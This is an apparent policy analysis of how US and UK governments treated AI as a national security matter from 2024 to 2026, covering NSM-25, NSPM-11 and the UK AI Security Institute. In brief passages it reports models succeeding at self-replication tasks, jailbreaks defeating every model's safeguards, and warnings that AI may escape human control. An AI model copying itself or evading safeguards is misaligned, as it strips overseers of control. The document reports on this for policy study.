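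### Britain's Strategic Defence Review

The closest British counterpart was the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, led it with a retired general and a former White House adviser on Russia. The reviewers recommended "greater use of autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" in the armed forces, including a "digital targeting web" by 2027. This network would use AI to connect sensors with weapons so that forces could find and hit targets faster. Ministers accepted all 62 recommendations and promised more than £1 billion for the network and related technology.

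The reviewers treated Russia as the most immediate threat and AI mainly as a tool for dealing with it. They did not propose military control over civilian AI companies or their models. Their proposals count as ordinary procurement in the sense that the military decides only about its own tools, even though they raise the share of defence money that goes to AI. Ministers presented their main civilian AI strategy, published that January, as a plan for economic growth.

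### Congress, Parliament and the public

Members of Congress often talked about an AI race, but they were cautious about exceptional measures. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force published a 273-page report on AI. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes it as guidance for a global race for leadership. The task force's report had a chapter on national security, but it also had chapters on privacy, civil rights, farming and health care.

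The best test of whether lawmakers accepted the national security argument came in 2025, when House Republicans proposed to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the country would lose the AI race to China without the ban. The House passed it in May by one vote, but as a small part of a large tax and spending bill, so the vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI. In July the Senate voted on the ban separately and removed it from the bill, 99 to 1. The appeal to national security had persuaded almost no senators to override ordinary state law.

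Congress did not create the AGI programme that its China commission had recommended, but it accepted narrower measures on the military's own use of AI. In the annual defence bill of December 2025, it barred DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems and told the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for AGI.

British ministers did not need a vote in Parliament to adopt the defence review. The House of Commons Defence Committee had already pressed the military to move faster on AI, complaining in January 2025 that the Ministry of Defence's use of AI fell short of the ministry's rhetoric. But Parliament's biggest fight over AI that year was about copyright. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which creative works they had used for training, and the government eventually passed its data bill without that requirement.

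In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stronger regulation, polled about 1,000 Americans. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose to be careful and prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, rather than go as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Mentioning terrorists made that answer attractive, but it also means that many respondents saw security as a reason for more control.

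Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 using more neutral wording. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

British results were similar. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI. In that poll, 87% supported a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would ban AI smarter than humans. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024 and found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier.

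The pollsters did not ask whether AI should be a matter for security agencies, so the polls cannot show whether the public accepted or rejected securitization itself. They are evidence against the idea that voters were demanding an AI race.

### Did safety advocates help cause the shift?

AI safety researchers had been warning about catastrophe for years. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The nuclear comparison was likely to interest defence officials, and some people in the safety community later regretted it. When the China commission called for a Manhattan Project, one commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, wrote that an arms race was about the least safe approach and that "we contributed".

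*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a more theoretical version of this charge. It calls Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project "performative", meaning that telling the story makes it more likely to come true. The argument draws on work by Nathan Sears, who studied why great powers in the twentieth century failed to deal with threats to all of humanity and found that leaders tended to put their own nation's security above humanity's. A warning that AI endangers everyone can therefore become a reason to build it before China does.

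Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have both used talk of an arms race and "existential" risk to speed up military use of AI that would fail older safety standards. They favour the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should estimate risks but a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now do both, and that they have weakened engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in the process.

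This charge is partly fair, as Anthropic's submission shows. The company asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use "the full extent of their existing authorities" to speed up AI development and purchasing. But it also asked for tests and for rigorous security and reliability standards. ARI defended a civilian institute whose job was to find dangerous capabilities. Treating companies and safety groups as one bloc obscures that some of them wanted more scrutiny.

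Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also criticises the security argument, but his worry is that governments will stop regulating AI altogether, rather than Khlaaf and Myers West's worry that the military will adopt unsafe AI. He agrees that AI is a security problem and thinks this calls for stronger rules. He calls the opposite view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that regulation seriously slows companies down, and that the extra speed makes a country safer. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

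OpenAI used the same narrowing gap to argue for fewer rules. The disagreement is about how much a short lead is worth. Aschenbrenner thought a few months could decide a war, in which case even a small delay might be dangerous. Abiri thinks a lead that disappears in months is not worth the permanent loss of safeguards, especially if more people can make biological weapons as a result.

Defenders of the safety community reply that the risks are real and that officials needed to hear about them. Some evidence supported this by early 2025. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had supported this finding. GCHQ was also already studying the problem for itself. In January 2024 its National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost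 certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks.

Security agencies would probably have taken an interest in AI even if safety advocates had said nothing. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Congress had set up a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, Britain's Ministry of Defence had published an AI strategy in June 2022, and the US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China that October. Safety advocates probably had more influence on which dangers officials studied than on whether security agencies got involved. Early defence policy was mostly about weapons and competition with China, while the British taskforce that recruited AI safety researchers in 2023 went on to test whether models could help make pathogens or escape human control.

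## What did the October 2024 national security memorandum change?

President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, before most of the speeches and submissions that presented AI as a security matter. He had ordered it a year earlier in Executive Order 14110. The memorandum gave the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) a defined role in testing frontier models and pushed military and intelligence agencies to adopt such models faster.

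The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the memorandum by far the most comprehensive statement of US national security policy on AI until then. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, officials took inspiration from early Cold War strategy papers. One such paper, NSC-68, recommended a huge arms build-up against the Soviet Union in 1950. The published text of Biden's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), does not name China. It warns of "losing ground to strategic competitors", but also of misuse and accidents. Biden therefore treated both a rival's AI and the technology itself as dangers, which helps explain why he ordered more testing and faster adoption at once.

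### Who would test what

Section 3.3 of the memorandum divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies by subject and level of classification. The US AISI would be the main contact for private developers and would lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing", covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, would run classified cyber tests. The Energy Department would handle nuclear risks, because its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's warheads and already holds the secret data needed for such tests.

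| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models help with cyberattacks | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| US AISI | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| US AISI | Issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
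| Energy Department | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and US AISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| US AISI and Energy Department | Send the president their first annual reports on testing | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

Biden also required any agency that tested a model's safety to send its results to the US AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. This was a large role for the institute, which had about 30 staff according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

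The institute sent its reports to the president through his national security adviser, although it belonged to the Commerce Department. In each report, it had to summarise the test findings, say whether any fixes were necessary and had worked, and judge how good the test methods were.

Under Biden's memorandum, the institute could test a model for dangers to the public but had no role in deciding whether the model was fit for national security use. If the Pentagon wanted a chatbot to help plan operations, the Pentagon would evaluate it.

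The institute's tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression, but only "as appropriate". The test of two models, which had a deadline, was about threats to national security. Biden asked for guidance on some social harms, such as using AI to harass or impersonate people, but he set no date for testing any model for bias.

Developers could refuse all of this testing, and Biden added no new compulsion to the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110.

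### A civilian mandate in a security document

One can read section 3.3 as a victory for civilian oversight. According to CSIS, a senior official told reporters that the memorandum "serves as a formal charter" for the US AISI. Until then the institute had relied on the Commerce Department's general powers and on agreements with two companies. The president now named it the government's main contact for AI developers and told far larger and more secretive agencies to share their findings with it.

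One can also read the same section as making civilian testing a branch of security policy. A national security directive gave the testing its mandate, the first tests were for national security threats, and the results went to the national security adviser. Planning classified tests with intelligence agencies would also bring the routine contact that the Paris School stresses.

The first reading fits the 2024 text better. A civilian office led the general testing, and the security agencies mostly took subjects that needed their expertise, as one would expect of a proportionate response. Cyber testing is the main exception, because both the US AISI and the NSA were to do it. But the second reading identifies a real weakness. The institute's strongest mandate now came from a document that any later president could withdraw without Congress, and that justified testing mainly by national security.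 An official could drop the work on bias and still claim to be carrying out most of section 3.3.

### Faster adoption and better-guarded companies

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington. Stars and Stripes (2024) quoted him calling it the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI in national security and managing its risks. He worried that the United States could have the best AI and still lose to its competitors by not using it.

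Section 4 responded to this worry. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and the group had 210 days to propose changes to federal purchasing rules. Biden wanted faster purchases and a real chance for companies without experienced contracting teams to win work. Agencies also had to revise their hiring and speed up security clearances where appropriate, and the Pentagon had to study whether it could develop AI jointly with allies.

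Sullivan argued that safety rules would speed adoption, because officials who doubt a system's reliability are slow to use it. CSIS added that staff in large bureaucracies often avoid new tools for fear of breaking a rule they don't know about, so a clear list of banned uses could reassure them. It also noted that agencies had struggled with the same hiring and purchasing reforms for years.

Other parts of NSM-25 treated the AI industry as something to protect. Intelligence officials had to review whether their priorities gave enough weight to foreign spying on AI companies and chipmakers, and list the points where a foreign state could disrupt the supply chain. Sullivan said this would bring "more resources and more personnel". Biden also used the language of security to argue for a more open policy, making it a national security priority to admit more skilled foreigners.

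A classified annex dealt with other sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Biden had published Executive Order 14110 in full, so the annex was a step towards secrecy. The step was modest, because presidents often classify national security directives entirely and he published nearly 40 pages of this one.

### Prohibited and high-impact uses

On the same day Biden's staff published a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI of every kind in national security systems, while the memorandum was mostly about frontier models. It contained a list of nine prohibited uses. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

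- track people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right, such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's asylum claim or immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- remove the human "in the loop" from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons

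A second category, "high-impact" uses, was legal but needed safeguards. These uses included tracking people in real time by their biometrics for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and working with sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Before such a use, an agency had to follow twelve minimum practices, including comparing the expected benefits with the risks, testing the system in realistic conditions, looking for unlawful discrimination, training the operators and making clear which human was accountable. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

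These rules restricted agencies less than they appear to. Several prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and the nuclear rule repeated a policy from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Autonomous weapons remained under a separate Pentagon directive. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The rules gave people harmed by a violation no right to sue.

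Still, the framework required chief AI officers to report each waiver to the head of their agency and the national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the number of waivers every year. Agencies also had to send an annual list of their high-impact uses to the national security adviser, but not to the public. The framework counts against securitization on the test of displacement, because Biden extended rules on discrimination and privacy to the agencies where such rules are hardest to enforce.

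### What agencies carried out

Every testing deadline fell after President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, but the US AISI had started before then. In November 2024 it set up and chaired a taskforce on national security risks from AI, with members from the Pentagon, the NSA, and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. This was roughly the arrangement Biden had described, with a civilian office coordinating much more powerful agencies.

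The institute also probably met its target of testing two models. It tested OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart before the model's release in December 2024. Its exercises with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would count as the second test. The published results for o1 covered cyberattacks, biology and software development, but not bias or privacy. In January 2025 the institute issued a second draft of its guidance on how developers should manage misuse.

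Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration had begun testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024, six months before NSM-25, so the memorandum made existing work official. The work continued under President Trump, who had promised to undo Biden's AI policy, and in August 2025 the two organizations announced a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions.

Outsiders can check much less of the rest. The NSA's cyber tests were to be classified and the annual reports went to the president, so the lack of a public result does not show that an agency ignored its task. This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the civilian institute received the results it was due.

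### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The revocation was one item in a longer order, Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* reports that three days later Trump signed another order telling his advisers to find any actions taken under Biden's order that were or might be "inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" his own policy.

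In *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thought the revocation itself had little practical effect because agencies had essentially finished the tasks in Biden's order. That is right about the many one-off reports and guidelines, but it understates the loss of the reporting duty on frontier developers. Officials had proposed a rule for this in September 2024 but never finished it, as ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next* noted, and Trump froze all such unfinished rules.

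The US AISI survived because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. Biden's rules for civilian agencies' own use of AI lasted until April 2025, when Trump's budget office replaced them with M-25-21, which still required safeguards for a category of high-impact uses.

Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day, but Trump left it in force for more than sixteen months. During that time, the main presidential text giving a civilian body the lead in testing frontier models was a national security memorandum, because the broader order behind it was no longer in force.

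Deregulation explains the events of January 2025 better than securitization does. Trump kept NSM-25 and dropped the executive order, which contained the protections for workers and consumers. That could suggest securitization, but the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order and, according to CSIS, some of NSM-25 matched Trump's own views, such as his wish for much more electricity for AI. Trump also gave up a reporting duty that rested on national defence law, which a president trying to extend security control over AI companies would have had good reason to keep.

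### How NSPM-11 differs

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The new memorandum also rescinded the "associated guidance", which would include the framework of prohibited uses.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Faster purchases, with checks on safety | The newest models "without delay", from several suppliers |
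| Testing models before public release | US AISI leads | Not covered |
| Prohibited uses | Nine, in some detail | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Twelve minimum practices | Left to a policy due on 3 September 2026 |
| Accountability | Agency heads, chief AI officers, governance boards, and privacy and civil liberties officers | Commanders and agency heads |
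| Other countries | Build shared international rules | Collect intelligence on foreign AI, including AI policies that pose a threat |

The two presidents wanted much the same thing on adoption. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House accused Biden of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and making them dependent on single suppliers. The complaint about burdens has some basis, because the twelve practices did mean extra work. But Biden had told agencies to encourage competition and keep access to a wide range of systems, so the complaint about suppliers does not match the text. Agencies may still have become more dependent in practice. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model cleared for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, and Trump's rule that vendors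 may not disable systems came out of a dispute with that company.

Priorities changed more clearly than goals did. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Sullivan had argued that safeguards would make agencies faster, while Trump blamed "undue bureaucracy" for slowing them down.

The two memoranda differ most on rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that Trump told agencies to respect the Constitution but said little about how. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticised his references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The wording matters because Biden's framework had restricted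 AI in immigration decisions, which affect people who are not citizens. The meaning of "bias" also changed. Biden's officials had to check whether a system worked worse for some demographic groups, while Trump prohibited "ideological bias".

EPIC's criticism is convincing on the prohibited uses but may be overstated on the safeguards. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems and told them to keep it consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If they followed M-25-21 closely, many of the twelve practices would return in some form, but that wording also lets them leave most of it out.

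*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, was more favourable. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write Biden's policies, found more continuity than change. He approved of Trump's emphasis on accountability, which runs from voters through the president to the commander who uses an AI system, but he doubted whether this White House would respect the limits it had written down. The concern is reasonable, because Trump relied on the chain of command to police itself. Biden's framework also required privacy and civil liberties officers to report on what agencies did, and agencies to protect staff who raised concerns.

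Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, saw a larger change, in which Biden sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing and Trump brought testing inside the security agencies. But these were different kinds of test. The US AISI looked for dangers to the public, while the agencies were already evaluating the systems they meant to use themselves under NSM-25. NSPM-11 sets more detailed requirements for the agencies' testing, including common methods from the NSA and a test range.

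In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for the Arms Control Association in September 2026, Michael Klare described Trump's policy as having become more cautious, citing the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful surveillance. Klare compared the policy with Trump's 2025 orders, which had stressed removing barriers, while EPIC compared NSPM-11 with Biden's framework. Both can be right, since Trump asked for more safeguards in 2026 than in early 2025 but spelled out fewer than Biden had in 2024.

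Much also depends on how the Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. Trump gave it until 3 September 2026 to do so. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping rewrite. Neither he nor Horowitz considered NSPM-11 a dramatic break.

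The most important difference for civilian oversight may be that Trump did not include the commerce secretary among the recipients of NSPM-11 and gave the department's testing institute no tasks. Biden had addressed his memorandum to the commerce secretary, among others, and given the institute more than half a dozen tasks. Trump's text defines "AI security" but does not use the word "safety". He had dealt with the testing of frontier models in a separate executive order three days earlier, so the omission does not prove that civilian testing had ended. But the institute did lose the charter it had received in October 2024, which Trump could easily withdraw because it was part of a presidential security memorandum.

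## What changed when the UK institute was renamed?

The UK AI Safety Institute had no founding statute, so ministers could change it as easily as they had created it. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that he was renaming it the AI Security Institute. He was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders. The institute stopped working on bias and did more work on crime. It continued to study whether AI could escape human control, and by late 2026 its directors were warning the prime minister about that danger.

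### The announcement in Munich

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained the change in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025). The institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

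A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing and domestic security. Its subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and ministers already planned to outlaw tools designed for this. "Security" therefore covered ordinary crime as well as threats to the state. Bigo warned that officials who handle several problems together come to see them as one. The institute now handled both bank fraud and biological weapons, though its remit had included criminals since 2023.

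The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, on what frontier models could do in sensitive areas of science. It would draw on GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and on the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership ministers had launched three months earlier. Ministers had promised in 2023 to use defence and intelligence specialists, so these links made an existing plan more formal. Kyle gave none of these bodies authority over the institute, which stayed in his civilian department.

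In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", a danger his officials had left out of the press release. He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. As evidence for his warnings, he said that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards, and that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions.

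Kyle was less open about new tests. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, but said "we can't discuss these results publicly", though they would be shared with allies. The institute had always planned to hold back sensitive results, so this was at most a small step towards secrecy. He also promised that testing would not be "a barrier to market access", so the institute still could not stop a release, just as in 2023.

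### Paris, Washington and economic growth

Three days before the Munich speech, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, which about 60 countries supported, including China and India. The British government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did too little on national security, according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* (2025). Vice President Vance, by contrast, attacked excessive regulation in his Paris speech.

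Kyle may still have mentioned free speech to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration. In Munich on the same day, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing speech. The institute had never policed speech, although it had studied disinformation and bias. Kyle said its staff were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and were not politicians. Wanting to avoid a quarrel would explain why he ruled out work the institute was hardly doing, but the only evidence for this motive is the timing and the wording.

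Economic growth was the other theme. Kyle argued that businesses would only use AI they could trust, and on the same day his department announced an agreement with Anthropic. Under it, Anthropic and the government's new Sovereign AI unit would look at how AI could improve public services and speed up science. The department made similar agreements with Cohere in June 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The OpenAI agreement was not legally binding. In January 2026 the department chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for job seekers on the government's website.

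These agreements look more like industrial policy than securitization, because ministers wanted investment and better public services and did not ask for guaranteed military supply. They did create a possible conflict of interest, because the department wanted investment and services from the same companies whose models its institute tested with their permission. If the institute published a damaging result, it could lose access to the models and embarrass its own ministers.

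### Was it a sharp turn?

The international law blog Opinio Juris described the renaming as a sharp turn from safety to security. Computing similarly reported that the institute would drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" for cybersecurity and crime. The claim about "the risks of AI" was wrong, since Kyle had just described loss of control as something to avoid "at all costs".

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was concerned that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's work. He was also concerned that they had not made clear who would deal with the harms it no longer covered.

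The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, also criticised the change. Two of its researchers, Khlaaf and Myers West, argue that AI developers have weakened engineering standards for safety. If they are right, a security institute that relies on red-teaming could make a model look fit for military use when nobody has shown that it is reliable. The British institute did not certify models for any use, which reduces this risk, but a minister or a general might still treat a reassuring test result as approval.

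The government replied that the new name described work the institute was already doing. In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle told MPs that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and that other parts of his department worked on bias. He made the same argument in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). In an ITN clip credited to Brooksl, he said he wanted to "be honest with the public". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had focused on security from the start.

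Much of the record supports them, since the institute had studied misuse from its first months. Some observers even thought its role had grown. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) called the role "broadened", and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a mandate that covers both safety and security.

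But Kyle's account leaves out that the institute's founding remit included bias and that the institute had run its own experiment on bias. This work was a small part of what the institute did, and ministers ended it.

Kyle's assurance that other officials would cover bias also lapsed when the government broke up his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in July 2026. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), reassigns online safety, disinformation and digital identity, among other subjects, but does not mention algorithmic bias.

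### What can be counted

| | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Cabinet Office |
| Technical staff | About two dozen researchers | More than a hundred |
| Research | Misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, safeguards | The same subjects without bias, plus criminal misuse and much more on alignment |
| Research grants | None yet | £27 million fund for alignment, with other funders |
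| Power to demand access or stop a release | None | None |

The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work for the prime minister and contains the national security secretariat. This puts the institute closer to security officials, but the stated reasons for the move were economic. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office at the same time, and a new AI Taskforce there was to pursue "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". If the government had wanted security agencies to control AI testing, it could have given the institute to GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence.

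Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat at the cabinet table, put the number of technical experts at more than a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Part of this growth probably came before the renaming, since Kyle had already claimed in Munich to have the largest government team of its kind in the world.

The institute's leaders have come from both security and civilian backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director in early 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*. By September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street. That month Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*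 (2026). Paris School scholars would pay attention to Beaumont's appointment, but it was only temporary.

Spending is harder to compare. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the latest Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Officials did not say how much of this was for the institute. But the government now budgets for AI testing and national cyber defence together, which is weak evidence of securitization on the test of money.

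### Loss of control, alignment and effects on society

Work on loss of control and work on alignment both did well at the institute after February 2025. Loss of control is the main AI danger that involves no enemy, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is one response to it. If the institute had become a security agency in practice, it would probably have neglected such dangers.

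The institute's 2025 research agenda covered autonomous systems, alignment and ways to control models that might be untrustworthy, as well as cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund that started at £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the first 60 projects received money. The institute's 2024 grant programme, on how society could withstand harm from AI, was worth £8.5 million. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supported the Alignment Project from the beginning, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Their support added money and computing power, but it also meant that companies were helping to pay for research run by the body that tested their models.

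In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. It found that models' success rate on tasks related to copying themselves had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, in simplified test environments. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* (2025) reported that the institute's testers now took much longer to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, though they still found ways round every system's safeguards. The institute had previously published mostly separate studies, so the report was a more useful public account than anything it had produced under its old name. But the report grouped many results together, so readers could not always tell which company's model had done badly.

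The institute also continued its research on AI and society, but on different subjects. A third of the British people surveyed for the trends report had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year. Researchers from the institute and several universities had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with chatbots. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These findings are as relevant to ordinary election campaigns as to enemy propaganda. Among the social harms in the founding remit, bias and discrimination were the most clearly displaced.

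On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) came out the next day, when Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs. Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but thought that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

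This is a warning about "safety" as AI researchers used the word in 2023, because the danger comes from the technology and does not depend on a hostile state. Burnham's response was also closer to Corry's risk management than to defence against an enemy. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would be based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good.

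Burnham raised a more conventional security threat in the same session. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that the government suspected AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the work and pensions ministry. Better detection may account for some of the increase in reports, but he gave Parliament evidence it could question.

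### The AI bill

The government could have given the institute a basis in civilian law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and the new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, media reports said the planned bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the government's AI institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Arm's-length status would have made the institute harder to rename and more independent of ministers looking for investment.

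No such bill appeared. Ministers delayed it in early 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and later talked about a wider bill that would include copyright. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by the existing regulators for sectors such as medicine or finance (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Her reply did not answer the question, because those regulators oversee particular uses of AI and not the training of general-purpose models.

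Pressure for an AI law grew. *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* (2025), an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, called for the institute to have a legal basis and regulatory powers. In a Commons debate that December, one MP asked the government to "restore safety to the heart of AI policy" and strengthen the institute's legal remit (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 included plans on cybersecurity and national security but again no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

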